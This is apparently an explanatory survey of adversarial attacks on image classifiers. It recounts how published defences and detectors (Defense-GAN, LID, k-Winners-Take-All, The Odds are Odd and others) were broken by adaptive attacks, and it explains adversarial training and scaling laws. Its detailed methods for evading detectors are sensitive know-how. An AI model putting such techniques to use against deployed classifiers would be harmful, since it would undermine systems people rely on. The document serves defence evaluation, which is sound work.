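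The paper argued that this inner loop would make white-box gradient attacks difficult. The Carlini–Wagner attack, run through the loop with no limit on the perturbation, fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time and the weakest 30% of the time. Athalye and colleagues took this as evidence of broken gradients, because an attacker with no limit should always succeed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first searched for adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. They found one for every digit they tried, at an average L2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. The idea behind the defence was therefore unsound, because the generator could itself produce adversarial examples.

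In practice, the defence's gradient descent often changed these images slightly and spoiled the attack, so the team used BPDA instead. BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time within an L2 distance of 4.0, which is large for MNIST and nearly three times the distance needed to fool the undefended classifier. The inaccuracy of the gradient descent therefore gave Defense-GAN some real protection against the attacks available in 2018.

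Carlini left fully breaking Defense-GAN as an open challenge, and the 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, by Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), met it. Its attack again searched among the generator's images, but added small random perturbations to each candidate and averaged the loss over many of them. The classifier then had to misclassify nearby images as well as the candidate itself, so it mattered less if the defence's loop stopped slightly off target. Within the same distance of 4.0, accuracy fell to 3%, or 5% with the settings Samangouei and colleagues had recommended.

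### The local intrinsic dimensionality detector

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours grow. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest images in a sample of clean ones, the estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) · (log(r₁/rₖ) + … + log(rₖ/rₖ))]

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) calculated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances between an input and its neighbours in each layer of a network. LID is high when the neighbours are all almost equally far away. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of about 1.4, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. They found much higher values for adversarial examples than for normal images, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart.

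They did try an adaptive attack whose loss penalised a high LID, but it never succeeded. This attack also had no limit on the perturbation, so Athalye and colleagues again suspected that the attack was at fault. They traced the failure to the gradient, which shows how to change the distances to the current nearest images but doesn't account for other images becoming the nearest as the attacked image moves.

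The attack required no knowledge of the detector. It targeted the classifier alone and continued until the classifier assigned high confidence to the wrong label. Within an L∞ budget of 0.015, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the adversarial examples, compared with 98% of unaltered images. A high LID may therefore be a by-product of particular attacks rather than a property of adversarial examples in general.

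Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, which reports separate experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the confidence of the adversarial examples and also tried examples made on a different network. LID was ineffective at characterising the examples transferred from the other network.

### How the defences' authors responded

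LID's developers told the team that they had intended it only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence, and the case study says so. It includes LID because readers might naturally use it as a detector, and because the LID paper's failed adaptive attack suggested that it was hard to evade. Bo Li, who co-wrote the LID paper, accepted the criticism when WIRED asked about it, saying that the attack "shows that there are some problems we need to take into account".

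Guo et al., who proposed the input-transformation defence, made the narrower point that it may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how the quilting works. The study records this in a footnote but did not test it. Such an attacker could still build a similar quilting process and attack that, as Carlini and Wagner had done with MagNet's autoencoders, but these experiments don't show how well it would work.

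Zachary Lipton, a co-author of the SAP paper, told WIRED that he had not looked at the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade all existing defences. Yang Song declined to comment because the study was under review at another conference, and Google declined to comment on the attack on its paper. The article also mentions some academic argument over details of the claims but does not specify them.

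## Thirteen defences that failed despite adaptive testing

Almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017. About a third did in 2018, and by 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues, nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they attacked thirteen of the newer defences again to see whether this testing had made them robust. All thirteen were weaker than their papers had claimed, and most added no robustness.

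Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences with existing techniques, whereas Athalye and colleagues had needed new ones for their 2018 attacks. Many defence papers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without tailoring it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that attack papers had contributed to this problem by usually presenting only the final, successful attack. Their own paper therefore describes the whole process for each defence, including the ideas that didn't work.

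### Selection and the authors' responses

The team chose defences from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, and required each defence to illustrate a distinct idea. If two defences seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the team kept only one. Some of the thirteen later failed in similar ways, but the paper reports every defence from the original selection, so the team did not pick cases by result.

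All thirteen research groups had published their code or supplied it on request. Before publication, Tramèr and colleagues offered each group the attack code or the adversarial examples. Twelve groups confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

The table gives the results. Unless it says otherwise, percentages are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

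| Defence | Idea | Original result | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Each layer passes on only its largest outputs | 50% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Reject images whose logits shift under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifiers | Model how each class produces images, and reject unusual outputs | Above 0% even at 25/255 | At most 1% |
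| Robust sparse Fourier transform | Compress the image before classifying it | Over 75% with 55 changed pixels (MNIST) | Fails at a median of 14.8 changed pixels |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Train towards a fixed target point for each class | 24% under a standard attack | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Many yes-or-no networks spell out a code for the class | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Train several networks to disagree about wrong classes | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
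| EMPIR | Majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency (speech) | Compare the transcript of part of a recording with the whole | Some attacks failed even with no limit | All succeed; median distortion 46, against 41 undefended |
| Mixup Inference, with adversarial training | Blend the image with random others | About 57% | 43.9% |
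| ME-Net | Delete random pixels and rebuild the image | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% with adversarial training |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | One adversarially trained detector per class | 30% or 55%, depending on the version | 11% or 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Reject images that noise changes or that lie far from a boundary | PGD succeeded 8.5% or 32% of the time at 0.1, depending on the loss | 0%; under 1% on ImageNet |

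Four of the thirteen papers contain no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks, according to the study itself: those on the sparse Fourier transform, the softmax replacement, error-correcting codes and EMPIR. The claim that nearly all defence papers now test adaptive attacks is therefore too strong for this group.

### Six recurring themes

Tramèr and colleagues sorted their methods into six themes, with simplicity as the general rule. They started each time from ordinary gradient descent and added something only when that did not work. An attacker can usually find out why a simple attack failed, whereas a complicated one may have failed for several reasons at once.

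One theme is to attack the whole defence. The original evaluation of the sparse Fourier transform defence used adversarial examples made for the bare classifier and showed that compression removed their effect. An attacker who includes the compression in the gradient calculation gets perturbations that survive it. This was easy because every step was already differentiable and only needed rewriting in software that computes gradients automatically. The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack then needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. The original claim of over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels was implausible, since changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people see a different digit.

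Another theme is to find the parts of a defence that matter and concentrate the attack on them. The generative classifier adds up four terms for every class, and the sum is hard to optimise with gradient descent. The team found that only one term, which measures how well the model predicts the label, differed much between classes. PGD on that term alone brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defence based on error-correcting codes used a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the chain and switching to the Carlini–Wagner loss cut accuracy from 57% to under 20%, and repeated attacks on each wrong label brought it below 5%.

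The attacker can also choose an easier objective. A good loss is often easier to write for one particular wrong label than for any wrong label, so the team ran many of its attacks once for each wrong class and kept the best result. A more unusual objective is feature matching, in which the attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and alters the attacked image until the values in some layer of the network resemble those produced by the chosen image. Everything computed from that layer onwards then looks normal, including whatever a detector measures. On CIFAR-10, the generative classifier works on features from an existing network, and matching those features fooled both the classifier and its detector every time.

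A new training loss may also require a new attack loss. The softmax replacement trains a network to place each image near a fixed target point for its class, then assigns the label of the nearest point. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded the team of defensive distillation. But dividing the logits by a constant, which had helped break distillation, only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. When the team instead minimised the distance to each wrong class's target point, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

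The attack loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always corresponds to a stronger attack. If gradient descent optimises a good loss poorly, the attacker should try other settings or another optimiser, including black-box methods that don't use the network's gradients.

The last theme is defences combined with adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding, a network that trains on weak adversarial examples learns to resist only weak attacks. ME-Net deletes random pixels and trains on BPDA examples computed without averaging over the random choices. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged each gradient over 40 choices, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. The same network design keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so the added defence made it weaker.

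*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* shows why adaptive attacks should be simple. Its detector accepts an image only if random noise leaves the prediction roughly unchanged and a gradient attack can change the label within a few steps. The paper's adaptive attack summed four losses, two of them not differentiable. The code also omitted the sign operation from PGD, both in the attack and in the detector's step count. Tramèr and colleagues avoided a combined loss. They made an adversarial example that the model classified with high confidence, then used binary search along the line back to the original image to find a point that passed both tests.

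### A loss whose maximum is a failed attack

Earlier studies had mostly attributed failed attacks to losses that gradient descent could not optimise. An attack can also fail because its loss is inconsistent, meaning that even perfect optimisation may produce an image that the classifier labels correctly.

One version of asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, has a detector for each class that scores the image. The defence labels the image with the highest-scoring class, but rejects the image if that score is too low. The original adaptive attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. The table uses invented scores and a rejection threshold of 2.

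| Image | Correct class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Original loss | Highest wrong score minus correct score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | Correct |
| Perturbation 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −3 | Correct |
| Perturbation 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Wrong |

If these are the attacker's only options, an attacker who maximises the original loss will choose perturbation 1, which raises every score by 4 and doesn't change the label. Maximising the difference between the scores instead leads to perturbation 2, which succeeds. This difference is positive exactly when the label is wrong, but a positive difference doesn't prevent the input from being rejected.

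Tramèr and colleagues used a two-stage attack to avoid rejection. For each wrong class, they first raised its score above all the others by a small margin, then kept raising it so that the defence would accept the image. At a false-positive rate of 5%, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, a little below that of ordinary adversarial training.

The other version uses a separate classifier to choose the label and then applies only that class's detector. The original attack tried to fool the detectors of all the wrong classes, which wasted much of the budget. Targeting one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. The team had expected this defence to survive, because its design was simple and its inventors seemed to have done everything right.

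### k-Winners-Take-All: a network full of jumps

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) broke gradients deliberately, whereas most defences that break them do so by accident. They replaced the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. In the strongest version, k is a tenth of the number of outputs in the layer.

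Suppose a layer produces 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50 and keeps only the largest. If a tiny perturbation changes the first two to 1.99 and 2.00, the layer keeps the second unit's output instead of the first's. The next layer weights these two units quite differently, so its outputs jump, and the jumps can multiply from layer to layer.

Xiao and colleagues argued that such jumps lie close together in the space of images but are rare in the space of weights, so they obstruct attacks but not training. They knew about BPDA but knew of no smooth function that could replace theirs. Even if one existed, they expected its errors to build up over the layers until the gradient was useless.

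They ran standard gradient attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and transferred adversarial examples from other networks, but designed no attack specifically for these jumps. The lowest accuracy was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.7% with adversarial training, compared with 43.6% for an adversarially trained ReLU network. They pointed out that the transferred examples did less damage than the white-box attacks, whereas the reverse would have been a symptom of gradient masking.

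That comparison was weak evidence because transfer attacks often fail. Two networks with the same design but different starting weights can differ greatly internally, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An attack that queries the defended network itself would have been a better check. The gradient attacks had also run for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts.

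With 400 steps of PGD, the loss jumped around and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. The team then plotted the loss close to an image and found a series of plateaus, with sudden jumps between them after changes of far less than 0.1%. The gradient correctly described the current plateau but contained no information about the next one.

The successful attack smoothed out the plateaus by measuring the loss at many nearby points. The usual form of such an estimate, for random noise δ with standard deviation σ, is

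g(x) = average of δ · [loss(x + δ) − loss(x − δ)] / (2σ²)

If the loss is higher at x + δ than at x − δ, the estimate moves towards δ. The formula uses only values of the loss, so the estimate includes jumps in full. The longer version of the study instead gives a formula that averages the network's own gradients. This is probably a mistake, since those gradients would miss the jumps, and the shorter conference version describes finite differences.

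The attack ran for 100 steps, each using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, for a total of about two million evaluations per image. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The jumps had also made the adversarial training much less effective. Without them, it would have preserved over 40% accuracy.

### The Odds are Odd: matching the logits of a normal image

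Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used noise to detect adversarial examples. They noticed that adding noise to one tended to move its logits back towards the correct class, while the logits of a normal image changed little. Their detector measures how far the predicted class's logit exceeds that of every other class, first without noise and then on average with noise. It rejects the image if the lead over any class drops by too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.1% of ordinary PGD examples and rejected 0.2% of unaltered images.

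Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and used EOT, averaging the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image so that the wrong label would survive the noise. The detector still caught 71.4% of the adversarial examples, with 4.5% false positives. An attack that computed gradients through the detector itself worked less well.

The table shows why averaging wasn't enough. The numbers are invented and measure the lead over one other class. Suppose the detector rejects an image when the lead drops by more than 3.

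| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| PGD | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest perturbation | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Logit matching | 8 | 7 | 1 |

PGD makes the network far more confident in the wrong label than it is in its labels for normal images, so the wrong label's lead can fall a long way when noise is added. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the correct label. Averaging PGD over noise makes the wrong label more stable but does not reduce the excessive confidence. To pass the defence's test, an adversarial example needs a lead similar to that of a normal image, both with and without noise.

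Tramèr and colleagues therefore took an unaltered image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²,

where z gives the logits. This is feature matching applied to the last layer. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A stricter-looking version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught just 10%, because it needs looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many normal images. Once the attack also matched the logits under noise, neither version caught any.

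Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found almost the same attack. They crafted adversarial images to match the average logits of normal images in the target class, with and without noise. This reduced the detection rate to 2.2% or less at a false-positive rate of 5%. Averaging an ordinary attack over noise had left the detection rate between 49% and 88%, depending on the strength of the noise.

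They then tried to repair the detector by training a small network on the logits of their new adversarial examples. This network caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% after they adapted the attack to it. Several rounds of retraining against the adapted attack raised this to 2.9%. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logits cannot reliably reveal adversarial examples, though they tested only one network, which was not adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues thought logit matching would probably fail on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are much harder to steer, but did not test this.

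The detector also shows that a plausible robustness claim can be false. Its robust accuracy was zero, although it was one of the two detectors whose claims did not look suspicious in Tramèr's later comparison with robust classifiers.

### Mixup Inference: averaging failed attacks

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, blended each incoming image x with a random clean image s:

x̃ = 0.6x + 0.4s

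In the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the defence makes 15 such blends, each with an image whose label differs from the predicted one, and averages the network's outputs. Blending shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to 4.8/255 and places it on a picture the attacker did not prepare for. The network has trained on blended images with blended labels, so it should still recognise the original content. Pang and colleagues expected adaptive attacks to struggle, because blending in another picture changes an image far more than adding a little noise does.

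The strongest version started from an adversarially trained network that had 42.5% robust accuracy without blending. With blending, accuracy was 63.4% against an attacker who ignored the defence and about 57% under the adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues considered the small gap suspicious because knowing the defence should normally help an attacker much more.

The paper's appendix described a reasonable attack that averaged the gradient over several blends at each step. The code instead ran PGD several times to make separate adversarial examples and then averaged the images. Perturbations that each fail are unlikely to work when averaged, and they can cancel out. If one run raises a pixel by 8/255 and another lowers it by 8/255, the average leaves the pixel unchanged.

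The new attack computed gradients through the whole blending procedure, with new random images at every step. After 50 steps of PGD, accuracy was 43.9%, only 1.4 points above that of the network without blending, so nearly all the remaining robustness came from adversarial training. The team stopped at 50 steps because each one took a lot of computation, but thought that more steps or restarts would probably lower accuracy further.

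### Ensemble Diversity and EMPIR: attacks that stopped too early

Ensemble Diversity is meant to reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. It trains several networks together and rewards them for assigning the probability left over from the correct class to different wrong classes. If one network's second choice for an image of a cat is "dog", another's might be "frog", so a perturbation towards "dog" should fool fewer of them.

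This design does not interfere with gradients, so standard attacks should have been enough. The original paper used many attacks, but three of the main ones (the basic iterative method, PGD and a version with momentum) are so similar that they tend to fail together. Two results were warning signs. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble seemed more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%. The basic iterative method also tended to beat PGD, although the two differ only in where they start.

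The attack settings probably explain the second oddity. Each attack took ten steps of a tenth of the budget, so no pixel value could move by more than the budget in total. The basic iterative method starts at the original image, so it can just reach the edge of the allowed region. In PGD, a value that starts at the lower edge can rise no farther than its original level.

Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages, with a budget of 0.01:

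| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary back towards the original, so it can succeed where PGD gets stuck. The attack was not yet available when the defence came out, but better PGD settings alone had already removed 41 of the 48 points.

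EMPIR combines one full-precision network with two that store their weights and outputs in only a few bits, and takes a majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three sets of probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. This loss broke their own rule about consistency, because the average can favour a wrong class while the majority still votes for the correct one, as may happen if the networks give the wrong class probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.95. An inconsistent loss can fail, but testing one quickly takes less work than designing a better one. In this case, the attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, at less than a third of the perturbation budget for which the EMPIR paper had reported 13.5%.

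### Limits of the study

Tramèr and colleagues were testing whether each of the thirteen defences had originally been evaluated strongly enough, and wrote that some versions of these techniques may well improve robustness. ME-Net gives some support for this. Its classifier had trained only on images with deleted and rebuilt pixels, not on adversarial examples, yet the team could not get its accuracy below 10% even after removing the preprocessing. An ordinary network's accuracy usually falls to zero at the same perturbation budget.

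The new accuracy figures are still upper bounds. For asymmetrical adversarial training, doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the team thought its estimate was close but could not prove it. The attacks are also not meant as templates. For any attack, someone can build a fragile defence that happens to stop it, which is one reason the team doubted that adaptive attacks could ever be automated.

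The thirteen are not a random sample, so their failure doesn't show how often published defences fail in general. The sample that Zimmermann and colleagues tested with planted adversarial examples also leaned towards known failures. Of the eleven defences whose original attacks failed that test, stronger attacks had already broken nine. The other two lost their claimed robustness once the researchers corrected the attacks.

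## Adversarial training: how it works, what it achieves and what it costs

Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples against a network while it learns and training it to label them correctly. It adds no filter, detector or randomness, so the result is an ordinary network on which attackers can usually run standard attacks. Several of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked kept some accuracy mainly because they included adversarial training.

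### Training on FGSM examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but L-BFGS made the adversarial ones expensive to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues made the method practical by using FGSM instead. Their training loss gives equal weight to the clean image and its perturbed version:

½ · loss(x, y) + ½ · loss(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)), y)

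"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" computed new perturbations throughout training, so the network always trained on examples made for its current weights. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

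For a linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. If the score is w·x + b, the correct class leads by y(w·x + b), and the attacker can reduce that lead by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Training on the perturbed images alone therefore minimises

log(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y(w·x + b)))

Suppose the correct class leads by 3 on an image and the attacker can reduce that lead by 5. The ordinary loss is only 0.05, but the adversarial loss is 2.13, so training keeps changing the weights until the lead is larger than the reduction the attacker can cause.

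Adversarial training also lowered the error rate on unaltered MNIST digits. A larger maxout network, with 1,600 units per layer, misclassified 1.14% of them after ordinary training and an average of 0.78% after adversarial training.

### How one-step training fails

A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples without becoming robust. FGSM uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal that label, which is called label leaking. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large budgets overfitted to them, did badly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. Tramèr and colleagues found on ImageNet that a network can also learn to mask its gradients, so that FGSM no longer finds the harmful perturbations.

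A fairly robust network's accuracy under PGD can drop to zero within a couple of epochs, or passes through the training data. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
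|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under FGSM reveals the collapse. Wong and colleagues detected it by running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch.

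They suggested that the random start helps by varying the perturbations. FGSM from the original image changes nearly every value by exactly ε, so the network may learn to resist only changes of that size. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful perturbations did more often change values by less than ε.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offered a different explanation, that a random start makes the perturbations shorter. If a value starts at a random point between −ε and ε and then moves by ε, it ends at the edge of that range half of the time and inside it otherwise. The typical L2 length is then about 82% of the maximum. FGSM relies on the loss being linear, which is closer to true over a shorter distance. Both explanations fit the collapse at a step of 16/255, which puts every value back at the edge.

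A random start often only postpones the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that success depends on the ability to recover from a collapse. FGSM training without a random start also produced a robust network if the researchers switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began.

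Larger budgets remain difficult for one-step methods. At 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD attack after FGSM training with a random start, and 30.65% after PGD training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested a newer one-step method, N-FGSM, on CIFAR-100. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 22.68%, close to the 23.78% from ten-step PGD training. At 32/255, its accuracy fell to zero, while PGD training kept 4.13%.

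### Training against PGD

Mądry and colleagues began by writing down what a robust network should achieve. With θ for the network's weights, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause on an image by perturbing it within the budget. For the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the weights that keep this worst loss low on average. If the worst loss were close to zero for every image, no perturbation within the budget could change a predicted label.

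Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses PGD to approximate it:

1. Take a batch of training images and their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD to raise the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights.
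5. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss.
6. Discard the perturbed images and continue with the next batch.

Step 5 ignores how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, which implies that, for a smooth function, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because a network with ReLUs isn't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

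The network also has to be large enough. Small MNIST networks that could learn the digits in ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. A boundary that must stay outside a region around each image is more complicated than one that only separates the images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a standard network's layers ten times wider.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
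|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the MNIST network had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. The attacks also rank in the order expected of working gradients.

### What independent tests found

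In their study of the ICLR 2018 defences, Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network and measured 47% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031, close to the 45.8% in the original paper. Their attacks succeeded on many images, but this was consistent with the paper's claims. They found no sign of obfuscated gradients and noted that the paper already included results for all of their tests for the problem.

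The other defence that survived in their study, cascade adversarial training, generates adversarial examples with an iterative attack on one network and adds them to the training data of a second. The second network otherwise trains on one-step examples, which take less computation to generate. Its robust accuracy was 15% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, which is half the usual budget.

Researchers call PGD training unbroken because no attack has reduced its accuracy far below the published figure. But an attacker who stays within the perturbation budget can still make the CIFAR-10 network misclassify more than half of the test images.

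### TRADES: balancing accuracy and robustness

PGD training asks for the correct label on the perturbed image and doesn't include the clean image in the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two aims. A classifier's robust error is its ordinary error plus its boundary error, which is the share of images that it labels correctly but that some allowed perturbation can change to a wrong label. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

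loss(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards predicting the correct label for the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and perturbed images, regardless of the correct label. This second term is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The original paper writes 1/λ where later papers write β.

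Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 on the worst perturbed image. The first term, −log 0.8, is 0.22, and the divergence is 0.19. With β = 1 the total is 0.42, and with β = 6 it is 1.38, most of which comes from the divergence. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original.

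Zhang and colleagues varied β on a small CIFAR-10 network and tested it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about two points and raises robust accuracy by one. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% under the same attack. Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES figure only to 56.43%, but a more varied set of attacks later lowered it to 53.08%. The original estimate was about 3.5 points too high, which is a small error for this field.

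### Larger networks and more data

The 53.08% comes from *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. This leaderboard scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255 show how much networks and data have contributed to robustness since TRADES. WideResNets are a common family of image classifiers, and the two numbers in their names give their depth and width.

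| Network | Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES, 2019) | CIFAR-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2019) | With extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | CIFAR-10 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | With extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | With generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
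| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | With images from better generators | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Unlabelled images are useful because the second term of TRADES doesn't need a label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with robust self-training, in which an ordinary network first labels the extra images.

The generated images come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. These images let researchers train on far more than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. With the same network design, robust accuracy rose from 57.14% when training on the original data to 70.69% with the better generators, though the training methods also changed between those results. Robust accuracy also rose with network size when one research team trained three networks on the same kind of generated data,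 from 58.50% for a ResNet-18 to 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured these effects together. They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images from seven generator settings of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, including this one for the loss under attack:

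loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A, B, a and b are positive constants, and B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are. With realistic images, the best use of extra computation is to increase N and D at nearly the same rate. For example, with a hundred times more computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many images.

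By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A WideResNet with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a point higher. The largest run, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The record run used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates the trend to almost a billion times more computation, and the exact limit could easily be wrong.

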